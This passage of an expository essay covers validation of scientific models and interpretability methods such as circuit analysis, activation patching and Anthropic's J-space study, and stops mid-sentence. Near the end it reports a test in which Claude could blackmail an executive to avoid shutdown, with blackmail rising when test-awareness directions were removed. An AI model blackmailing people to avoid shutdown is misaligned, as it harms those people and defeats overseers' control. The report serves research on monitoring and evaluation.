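In the two-substance example, rates of 1 and 1.2 fit the three readings about as well as two rates of 1.1. The two pairs predict readings of 0.388 and 0.384 after 1.5 hours, so the researcher can trust that prediction without knowing which pair is right. But if she removes the faster-decaying substance at the start (or either one, if the rates are equal), the first pair predicts a reading of 0.050 after 3 hours and the second predicts 0.037. This reading depends on a single rate, which the original data didn't determine. Drugs and mutations often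 act on single parts of a cell, so a model that describes the undisturbed cell very well may still predict its response to treatment poorly.

Some interventions don't have this problem. The ERK prediction was about a cell with part of its network blocked, and it was precise because all the parameter sets that fitted the data gave nearly the same answer. This agreement rules out errors in the parameters but not in the equations, which all the sets share. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore recommend using such predictions to test a model's assumptions. If one of them fails, adjusting the parameters can't fix the model.

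## What does it take to validate a model that cannot be fully tested?

A failed prediction can show that a model's equations are wrong, but people often have to rely on a model before they can check its predictions. A cardiologist has to decide who needs a defibrillator before seeing which patients die, and a government can't wait until 2100 to find out how much the climate will warm.

Validation means checking that a model represents its target well enough for a stated use. It is easy to confuse with verification, calibration and uncertainty quantification, which answer different questions about the same model.

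### Four jobs for one simulated heart

In *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling*, Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues (2022) used computer models of 24 real patients' hearts. Each model divides the wall of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, into a mesh of millions of small pieces and calculates how an electrical wave spreads through them. The shape of the heart and the position of any scar tissue come from the patient's scan. A cardiologist might use such a model to estimate the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

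Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Programmers look for bugs by running it on problems with known solutions. They also check that the mesh, which divides continuous tissue into small pieces, is fine enough to approximate it well. Galappaththige and colleagues compared a mesh with average edges of 0.43 millimetres to a finer one of 0.28 millimetres. The error in the simulated electrocardiogram (ECG) on the coarser mesh ranged from 1.7% in one patient to 10.9% in another, so a team that tested only one heart could choose a mesh too coarse for others. The true errors may be larger, because they were measured against the finer mesh, which is itself coarser than the edges of about 0.1 millimetres that researchers in the field often call "high resolution".

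Calibration adjusts uncertain inputs until the output matches measurements. For example, modellers often tune the tissue's electrical conductivity until the wave travels at the speed typical of human hearts. This tuning can hide a numerical error. Suppose a coarse mesh makes the wave 10% too slow. The speed is roughly proportional to the square root of the conductivity, so raising the conductivity by 23% restores the right speed. The model then matches the data only because the error in the conductivity cancels the error from the mesh, so modellers should verify a program before they calibrate it.

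Validation compares the model's predictions with the real system's behavior. The best evidence would come from calculating risk scores for new patients and following them to see whose defibrillators fire and who dies. Intermediate results, such as the order in which parts of the heart activate, are easier to check, but a model could get these right and still miscalculate the risk.

Uncertainty quantification means calculating how much errors in a model's inputs could change its output. Scar tissue looks bright on one kind of scan, and modellers commonly count anything more than three standard deviations above the average brightness of a reference region as scar, though other thresholds are also used. If switching from one reasonable threshold to another changes whether the model recommends a defibrillator, its advice is unreliable for that patient. Galappaththige and colleagues note that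 tools of this kind typically skip the uncertainty calculation for new patients because it takes too much computing.

### The argument that validation is impossible

Rykiel (1996) writes in *Testing ecological models* that some modellers call validation essential and others call it impossible. The best-known argument that it is impossible comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They wrote it when US agencies wanted validated models to support plans for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and they took "verified" and "validated" to suggest that a model had been shown to be true.

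They start from the premise that one can prove a claim only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Models of natural systems are open. For example, a groundwater model depends on how easily water flows through the rock across a whole region, but geologists can measure this at only a few places, and drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere might change the flow.

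Modellers therefore have to fill the gaps with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the water has reached chemical equilibrium with the minerals around it. If a prediction fails, the main theory or any of these assumptions may be wrong. If it succeeds, errors in two assumptions may have cancelled out, or a different model might have predicted the result equally well, a problem hydrologists call equifinality.

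The remaining premise is that a successful prediction doesn't prove a model true. If it rained, the street will be wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed a car. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the same mistake, known as affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with data can confirm a model, meaning make it more probable, but can never prove it.

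The logic is sound, but it can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one, because it applies equally to claims that nobody doubts. Oreskes and colleagues accept that it rules out proof of any scientific hypothesis. Their evidence about how models had performed is more worrying. They cite a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of such models against events years later, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they hadn't anticipated. Five cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they do show that a good match with the past is weak evidence about the future.

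### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. They usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false, because they simplified deliberately.

Parker distinguishes a model's success on one occasion from its reliability in a type of use. A storm-surge model is adequate in the second, stronger sense if forecasters who use it in their normal way, under normal conditions, are very likely to predict correctly whether the sea will pass a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. This depends on more than the model's accuracy, because the same equations may fail if the starting data are poorer or the computation takes too long. A model that is adequate for one purpose may also be useless for another. For example, a climate model that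 treats the ocean as a motionless slab of water can't show how currents will change.

This is a better target than truth because evidence can settle it in many cases. Engineers can check a forecast of tomorrow's wind power within a day, but they can't reasonably wait for a nuclear reactor accident to test a model of how the radioactive material would spread. They can test the model on releases elsewhere, but if those sites were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success provides only weak support. Parker acknowledges that it is often hard to say how much a test in one setting reveals about another.

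It is also unclear how to combine the evidence. Parker describes a team that asked a series of questions about the design and performance of its Rhine delta model, answered yes to them, and judged the model adequate for comparing water policies. The team didn't explain why those answers were enough.

If a model is judged by its adequacy for a purpose, someone has to choose the purpose and the standard. Oreskes and colleagues objected to calling a model adequate because it satisfies a regulation, since the regulation may itself be inadequate. They also worried that modellers who can't meet a standard will relax it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that judging by purpose can fail when one group produces data and another uses them, as in microbiome research. Producers who don't know what the data will be used for can hardly test whether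 they are adequate for that use.

A model's purpose needs particularly careful wording when the model is meant to explain. A heart model whose errors cancel may be adequate for predicting an ECG but not for explaining it. Parker lets a purpose include getting the answer for roughly the right reasons, which requires more than checking that the answer is correct.

### Setting the amount of evidence in advance

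Engineers have turned adequacy for a purpose into a procedure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its standard for models of medical devices, V&V 40 (for "verification and validation"), in 2018. Applied to the heart model, it works roughly as follows:

1. State the question. For example, should this patient receive a defibrillator?
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will calculate and what other evidence the cardiologist will have.
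3. Judge how much influence the model will have on the decision.
4. Judge how much harm a wrong decision could do. Influence and harm together determine the "model risk".
5. List the things that could undermine the result, such as software bugs, a coarse mesh, wrong inputs or unrepresentative test patients. For each, write down a scale of increasingly thorough checks and choose a level to match the risk. For software, the scale might run from no checks, through tests of separate pieces of code, to full compliance with a quality standard.
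6. Carry out the checks and decide whether the results are good enough for this use, including whether the validation tests were similar enough to it.

The same heart model could therefore need very different amounts of evidence:

| Use | Influence | Cost of an error | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next laboratory experiment | Low | Wasted time | A mesh check on one heart and a comparison with published recordings |
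| Advising a cardiologist who also has other tests | Medium | Death or needless surgery | Mesh checks on many hearts and a comparison with past patients' outcomes |
| Deciding alone who gets a defibrillator | High | Death or needless surgery | A study that follows new patients, with uncertainty calculated for each one |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a risk-based framework for physics-based and mechanistic models in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

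The procedure's main strength is that a team must say what would be good enough before it sees the results. But "model risk" leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which is what the checks are supposed to reveal. The team also writes its own scales and picks its own levels, so a lot depends on whether a regulator is willing to reject them. If nobody can create the conditions that matter, the checks in steps 5 and 6 cannot replace a test under them.

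### When the key conditions are out of reach

*On the validation of variable fidelity multi-physics simulations* (Patterson and Whelan, 2019) discusses one such case, a panel on the skin of an aircraft flying at about five times the speed of sound. The airflow heats the panel and makes it bulge, which changes the airflow and, in turn, the heating. Engineers can't learn how this loop behaves by studying the parts separately. A realistic test would need something close to a complete aircraft, but they want to use the model to help design that aircraft.

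Patterson and Whelan classify models by whether they are testable and whether they rest on well-understood principles. If a model is testable, engineers can compare its predictions with measurements, even if they don't understand why it works. If it is untestable but principled, they can trace each assumption to an experiment that supports it and check that the model follows logically from those assumptions. If it is neither, Patterson and Whelan advise doing research to make it testable or principled before relying on it.

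One proposal for a model without test data is to judge it by the theories it derives from, the track record of its modelling techniques, and qualities such as consistency with accepted science. Experts who admit their biases would make this judgement together with the people who have to use the model.

This is probably the best anyone can do before the first flight, but it is much weaker than a test. Each assumption about the panel could be well supported while the model still omits an interaction that appears only in flight. Patterson and Whelan also define credibility as decision-makers' willingness to use a model's predictions. A persuasive presentation could increase that willingness without adding any evidence that the panel will survive.

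### Which evidence counts most

A simple rule from probability helps to compare different kinds of evidence. When a model passes a test, the odds that it is adequate change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(pass | adequate) / P(pass | inadequate).

A test is informative when an inadequate model would probably fail it. If an adequate model would pass 90% of the time and an inadequate one 80%, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by only about 1.1. If an inadequate model would pass just 10% of the time, a pass multiplies them by 9.

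Matching the data used for tuning is therefore poor evidence, since calibration can make many bad models fit. Hydrologists often calibrate a model on one part of a record and test it on the rest. This is much better, but only the first test uses data that played no part in the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues report that modellers almost always find a mismatch and adjust the model again, so the second part of the record becomes tuning data too. This is the multiple-comparisons problem again. If a team tries 20 inadequate versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

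A model is less likely to pass a test by luck if the test differs in kind from the data used to tune it. A team that tuned a heart model on waves starting at the tip of the heart, for example, could test its predictions for waves that start elsewhere, or for a drug that slows the cells' recovery. One group working on nuclear waste objected that tests outside the intended use are a poor use of money and may reject models that are good enough. Oreskes and colleagues concede that this can happen, but consider varied tests important support for the ideas behind a model. The objection is reasonable when the intended use is close to conditions already tested, but much less so when the model has to work in conditions that nobody has observed. In that case, the only available evidence is how well the model predicts what happens in other unfamiliar conditions.

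Tests of components can expose cancelling errors that a test of the whole model would miss. An engineer might require that one component's results stay within 5% of measurements. Parker points out that a large error in a component needn't count against a model if another part reliably compensates for it. But compensation that works today may fail in new conditions, so a model that depends on it is risky to use for predicting them.

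Agreement among models looks like independent confirmation, but often isn't. Suppose the error of each model has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ because they share some assumptions. The error in the average of n models then has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 20 independent models, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.22σ. If ρ is 0.5, the result is 0.72σ, and even an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 0.71σ, the same as with two independent models. The spread of the models' answers doesn't reveal this, because a shared error moves all the answers together. Someone who estimated the error of the average from the spread of the 20 correlated models would get 0.16σ, less than a quarter of the true figure.

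Agreement between models is more informative when they differ in how they represent the process in doubt. If models that represent clouds in very different ways all predict similar warming, the prediction probably doesn't depend on any one treatment of clouds, though it could still depend on something they all leave out.

### Climate models

Climate models have most of these problems at once. Scientists run them for several possible paths of future emissions, and at most one of those paths will happen. The past record is a limited test, because greenhouse gas levels in 2100 may be far outside its range and modellers may already have used parts of it to tune the models. Modelling groups also borrow ideas and code from each other, so their models' errors are unlikely to be independent.

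Parker accepts that it is often unclear whether a climate model can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. She suggests asking whether it is adequate for a less demanding purpose, such as showing which changes are possible. A city planning flood defences could use that information, although it would still have to decide how much protection to pay for.

Scientists already judge climate models by purpose. Some models in CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison project, warmed unusually strongly in response to carbon dioxide. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some CMIP6 models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables. This is sensible if the fault affects warming much more than it affects those variables, and scientists have to find the source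 of the fault to establish that. In CMIP6, researchers could study how a model's treatment of cloud droplets and ice affected its warming.

Some newer climate models replace part or all of the physics with neural networks. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers using machine learning in medicine may leave an important quantity out of the inputs because it barely varied in the training data. In a physics-based model, known laws help to prevent this by indicating which quantities matter. A network trained on a few decades of weather could have a similar problem with carbon dioxide, which changed far less over that time than it might by 2100.

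Aldieri and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer that warns users or withholds the answer when a case is unlike the training data. This could work well in a hospital, where most patients resemble earlier ones. But when a model projects a much warmer climate, the layer might flag exactly the predictions that people want.

O'Loughlin (2026) argues in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* that credibility depends on component-level understanding, the ability to identify which part of a model makes it fail or work well. Many tools for explaining AI only relate inputs to outputs. O'Loughlin cites cases in which researchers traced unstable behaviour to network layers without physical constraints, or to an unsuitable mathematical representation of the data. Researchers who suspect a component can change it and see whether the problem disappears.

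This is a good argument for understanding components when the aim is to find and repair faults. O'Loughlin doesn't measure whether better-understood models predict better, and knowing which component produces a result doesn't guarantee that the component will keep working in a new climate. The case is strongest when the component enforces a physical law, as a layer that conserves energy does, because the law will still hold in a warmer world. A relationship between humidity and cloud that a network learned from today's weather may not.

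### Three questions about a causal claim

People also use models to support causal claims, and these claims can fail even when the model is good. *Assessing causal claims about complex engineered systems with quantitative data* distinguishes internal, external and construct validity. The heart models illustrate all three. Galappaththige and colleagues used them to repeat an earlier simulation study of pacemakers. They started the electrical wave either 0.2 or 4.5 centimetres from scar tissue and measured the volume of nearby tissue in which neighbouring regions recover at very different times. Starting closer to the scar gave a larger volume (p < 0.01), which the researchers treat as a sign of a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm.

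Internal validity is whether one thing caused the other in the cases studied. It is easy to achieve here because the researchers could move the starting point in the same simulated heart and leave everything else unchanged. In a hospital, doctors might avoid scar tissue more carefully in sicker patients, so comparing patients could confuse the effect of the pacemaker's position with the effect of the illness.

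External validity is whether the causal link holds elsewhere, such as in patients whose scars have different shapes from these 24, or in real hearts. To test this, researchers would need to vary the patients and the conditions.

Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. The simulations measured a volume of tissue, but what matters to patients is the risk of dangerous rhythms. If the volume is a good measure of that risk, it should rise and fall with other signs of risk (convergent validity). It should also be distinct from things it isn't meant to measure (discriminant validity), such as the size of the heart, since a large heart might have more of this tissue simply because it has more tissue overall.

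## What do interventions inside a neural network show?

Researchers can change any single activation in a neural network and rerun the network on the same input, just as they can rerun a simulated heart with only the pacemaker's position changed. If the output changes, they know their intervention caused it, but they still have to work out what that activation normally does.

Much of what the field knows about this problem comes from one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object and John the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. They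 proposed that these heads find the names, rule out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, and e raised to that number is how many times more likely Mary is than John. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times more likely than the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

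### Reading information with a probe

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that only observe a network from methods that change it. Probing only observes. To find out whether GPT-2 small represents which of the two names occurs twice, a researcher could:

1. Run the model on several thousand sentences and record the activations h at the last word.
2. Label each sentence 1 if the first name recurs and 0 if the second does.
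3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for label 1 and negative for label 0.
4. Try the probe on new sentences. Its score is its accuracy, the number of correct labels divided by the number of sentences.

Testing the probe on new sentences is essential. In GPT-2 small, h has 768 numbers, so a probe of this kind could fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 700 sentences.

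High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the network's behaviour. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different kind of probe might extract it.

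### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on a component. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(M∖K) for the average after ablating a set of components K. Then

effect of K = F(M) − F(M∖K).

The result depends on what replaces the component's output. Setting it to 0 is simple, but if a head's output is always between 5 and 7, later layers have never received a 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the average output over a reference set of sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over IOI sentences would preserve that information, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

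Wang and colleagues had found three heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called Name Mover Heads. When they ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Only four of the eight had closely resembled Name Movers before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspect that this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages robustness.

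Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda, who found that later components make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. If a head contributes 3 to the logit difference and other heads make up 2.8 when it is missing, the measured effect of ablating it is 0.2. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the component contributed nothing, although a large effect does show that the behaviour depends on it under the tested conditions.

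### Replacing an activation

Activation patching changes the information a component carries instead of removing the component. The researcher runs the model on a clean sentence and on a corrupt one that differs in the detail of interest, then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupt run. A common score is

share restored = (F_patched − F_corrupt) / (F_clean − F_corrupt),

which is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean behaviour and 0 if it does nothing. One can also copy a corrupt activation into the clean run and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose a behaviour involves two heads:

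| How the heads combine | Corrupt value of one head put into the clean run | Clean value of one head put into the corrupt run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No change | Full restoration |
| Both heads are necessary | Complete loss | No change |

Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that patching results also vary with the corruption method and the metric. To see how the metric can matter, suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 49% and John 1.4%, and a patch lowers both logits by 1. The logit difference doesn't change, but Mary's probability falls to about 26%.

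Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out which attention heads affect which others. It changes what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver, while the other heads keep their original outputs up to that point. The receiver can be the model's output or another head's queries, keys or values. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then takes values from the positions that match best.

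Working backwards from the output, the researchers found that four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) make the Name Movers selective. They alter the queries of the Name Movers, which then attend less to John and more to Mary. The S-Inhibition Heads receive their values from earlier heads that respond to the repeated name.

Those earlier heads could be passing on either the name itself or its position. When Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where the position differed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the name but kept the position, it fell less than 8% as much. This is good evidence that the heads pass on where the repeated name first occurred.

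Patching every connection separately is slow, so many researchers estimate the effects with gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score for a connection from component u to component v as

s(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v,

where x_u and x_u′ are the clean and corrupt activations of u, x_v is the input to v, and L is the metric. This is a local sensitivity multiplied by the size of the change, so it can be wrong when the effect is nonlinear. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that the method misses some of the S-Inhibition Heads when it keeps only a few connections, because each head scores low individually. Using the gradients only for a generous first selection, and a slower search after that, recovers all four.

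### Scoring a whole circuit

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues measure this as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average with only the circuit C intact. For their circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of F(M), which was 3.56, so people often say the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

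Both terms are averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel. A circuit whose output was 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the rest would get a perfect score. The score also depends on the type of ablation. Seth and colleagues cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that switching types can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

Faithfulness can't detect missing backups either. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, so by this measure it was better than the full one. Wang and colleagues therefore added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model after the same components K are ablated in both:

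incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, for every K within C.

It is minimal if every component v makes a difference after the removal of some set K:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference. There are too many possible sets K of components to knock out, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did well on these. But when they searched for the worst K one component at a time, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly. The explanation therefore captures much of what happens in the intact model, but not how the model behaves when certain combinations of components are knocked out.

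### Testing an algorithm

Faithfulness scores show that a set of components is roughly sufficient for a behaviour, but not which algorithm it carries out. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, tests the algorithm directly. For IOI one could proceed as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm with a named variable. Let P be the place of the repeated name (first or second), and let the algorithm output the name in the other place.
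2. Choose the activations that might hold P, such as the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads.
3. Take a base sentence and a source sentence. Run the algorithm on the base sentence, but with the source's value of P.
4. Run the network on the base sentence, but with the chosen activations from the source.
5. Repeat for many pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the number of pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree, divided by the number of pairs.

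In the sentence about Mary and John, the second name recurs. If the source sentence begins "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice gave", its first name recurs, so the intervention switches P to "first". The algorithm then rules out Mary and outputs "John". Merely damaging the component would rarely produce that particular mistake, just as damage would rarely produce the answer "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment, so a high IIA is good evidence about a component's role.

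The choice of pairs can inflate the score. If the two sentences have the same value of P in half of the pairs, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs. Patching a component that does nothing would then score 50%, provided the network gets the original sentences right. A more basic problem is that the test can become trivial if the match between variables and activations can be arbitrarily complicated.

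### Dormant pathways

A variable may correspond to a direction that spans many neurons rather than to whole attention heads. Researchers can search automatically for the direction with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but the search may find one that affects the output only when they intervene on it.

Take a network that receives a number x and outputs the same number. One component contains two neurons, with h₁ = x and h₂ = 0 for every input. A separate route carries x to the output, which is

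y = x + 2h₂.

Nothing uses h₁, and h₂ never changes, so the component plays no part in the behaviour. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, the neuron values are (1, 0) and (3, 0). Patching only the direction in which both neurons rise together shifts them equally until their average matches the source's. The average rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so the neurons become (2, 1) and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. This patch reproduces the source's output for every pair of inputs, even though patching the whole component changes nothing.

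Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this happens in real models, including GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The patched direction combines two parts. One correlates with the variable but has no effect on the output, and the other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. They called the result an interpretability illusion. They didn't reject the method altogether, and gave an IOI example in which knowing the circuit had helped them find a suitable direction.

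Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most researchers would find sensible. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching its whole component reveals the problem in the toy example, but this comparison isn't always decisive. A component might contain two signals that cancel when a researcher patches both, even though the network uses each of them. A pathway that is dormant on IOI sentences may also be active on other text. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the dispute is partly over definitions. But the toy example still shows that being able to control an output by intervening at some location isn't evidence that the network normally uses that location.

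### From used information to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues organise these problems into five principles, plus a preliminary one, that every result depends on how someone measured it. Researchers should:

- treat the unit of explanation, such as the head or the neuron, as a hypothesis;
- distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses;
- distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role;
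- distinguish the roles of components from their organisation, meaning how they depend on each other;
- look for what stays the same across conditions, and revise the unit of explanation if necessary.

The IOI work provides its strongest evidence on what information the network uses and how its parts are organised. Changing the position information had the expected effect, and path patching tested particular connections between heads.

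The evidence for what each head does is stronger for some heads than for others. To test whether the Name Movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also identified Induction Heads, which in other settings continue a repeated pattern. In this circuit, these heads supply a position instead, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how. They also left out some of the checks they wanted to make on the heads that detect duplicates.

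The choice of heads as the unit is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP except the one in the first layer without much harm, but when they ablated all the later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task. The MLPs must contribute something that the 26 heads alone don't explain.

The explanation predicted a new kind of failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, it was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

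It is less clear how far the results extend beyond the original sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small and describes about 80% as normal. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) says that the model doesn't solve the task at all, because it preferred the indirect object to the subject only 57% of the time and ranked the indirect object as its top prediction only 13% of the time. Much of this conflict might arise because the papers used different sentences, given how much one added sentence matters. The circuit is best understood as explaining one model's behaviour on a particular family of sentences.

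Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size even when the components change. If so, the three-step algorithm may be more general than the list of 26 heads. Yet later researchers sometimes use the detailed circuit as the standard for judging new methods. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, tests its method at points in the circuit where the paper treats the information present as known.

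### Attribution graphs

Tracing attention heads by hand isn't practical for a model like Claude, so Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* builds attribution graphs using a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, calculates the direct effect of each active feature and input token on later features and on the output. The graph also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so a graph dominated by them explains little.

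Researchers then test the graph by changing features in the original model. Swapping Texas features for California ones was in effect an interchange intervention, and it supports a claim about the features' role on that prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of their prompts. That fraction measures how often the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often the graphs are correct. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

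Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary, notes that the graphs show what information attention heads move but not why they attend to a particular position. This gap would be serious for IOI, because the main finding there is that S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Movers attend.

### A "global workspace" in Claude

Global workspace theory in neuroscience holds that the brain has many specialised processes, and that information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, argues that Anthropic's model Claude has a small set of representations with a similar function. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

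To find these representations, they calculated how a small change to the activations h in a given layer would affect the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Multiplying h by J, rescaling the result, and applying the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has a direction in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

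Different interventions support different parts of the claim. Most of these results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Claim | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reports draw on the J-space | Swap the concept it is about to name, using only the part of the concept's representation inside the J-space | The new concept reached the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside |
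| Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through it | Swap the intermediate step in 90 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 61%, compared with 28% for the part outside |
| Many processes can use the same content | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in 16 kinds of question | The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Reasoning depends on it more than routine processing does | Remove the ten strongest J-space directions at each position | Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the heaviest version, while judging sentiment hardly suffered |

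The evidence about reasoning is the strongest. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, the right number for an ant. The 28% also fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space. Removing directions gives weaker evidence, because difficult tasks may simply be easier to disrupt. The claim about many processes has only moderate support because most of the ordinary swaps failed, mainly where the original concept was already weak in the J-space.

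Another experiment shows that a readout can be misleading without an intervention to check it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the J-space at similar rates in four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model name the wrong language, and give Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence, so this representation of the language affected only two of the four tasks.

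They made that swap only in the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by drawing on the passage. A test with line lengths avoided this problem by changing the character count in the J-space at every position. This changed the model's answer when it had to say how many characters a line contained, but had no effect when it only had to continue the text with line breaks in the right places.

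Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that don't need the J-space as "automatic". But they also suggest defining automatic processing as processing that doesn't need the J-space, which would make that description true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need it.

A concept can be present even when its word is absent from the readout. The method covers only concepts that a single token can name, and J is an average gradient, so it can miss an effect that is positive in some contexts and negative in others, as with XOR. The readout did reveal something relevant to the model's behaviour in a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced explicit statements that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13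 in 180 runs. But Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the readout sufficient for safety monitoring, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

The comparison with the brain is looser than the name suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through the layers in one direction, whereas the theory describes recurrent loops. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed partly in response to their queries. Their scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't replicate the results. Outsiders can try the method on open models, but they would need access to Claude's activations to repeat the experiments on Claude.

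## Does a network's behaviour have only one mechanistic explanation?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names scored well on faithfulness, but so did a simpler one without the backup heads. A good score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. How strongly the score supports an explanation depends on how many others would have scored as well.

### What makes an explanation identifiable

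*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea of identifiability from parameters to explanations, which requires three choices:

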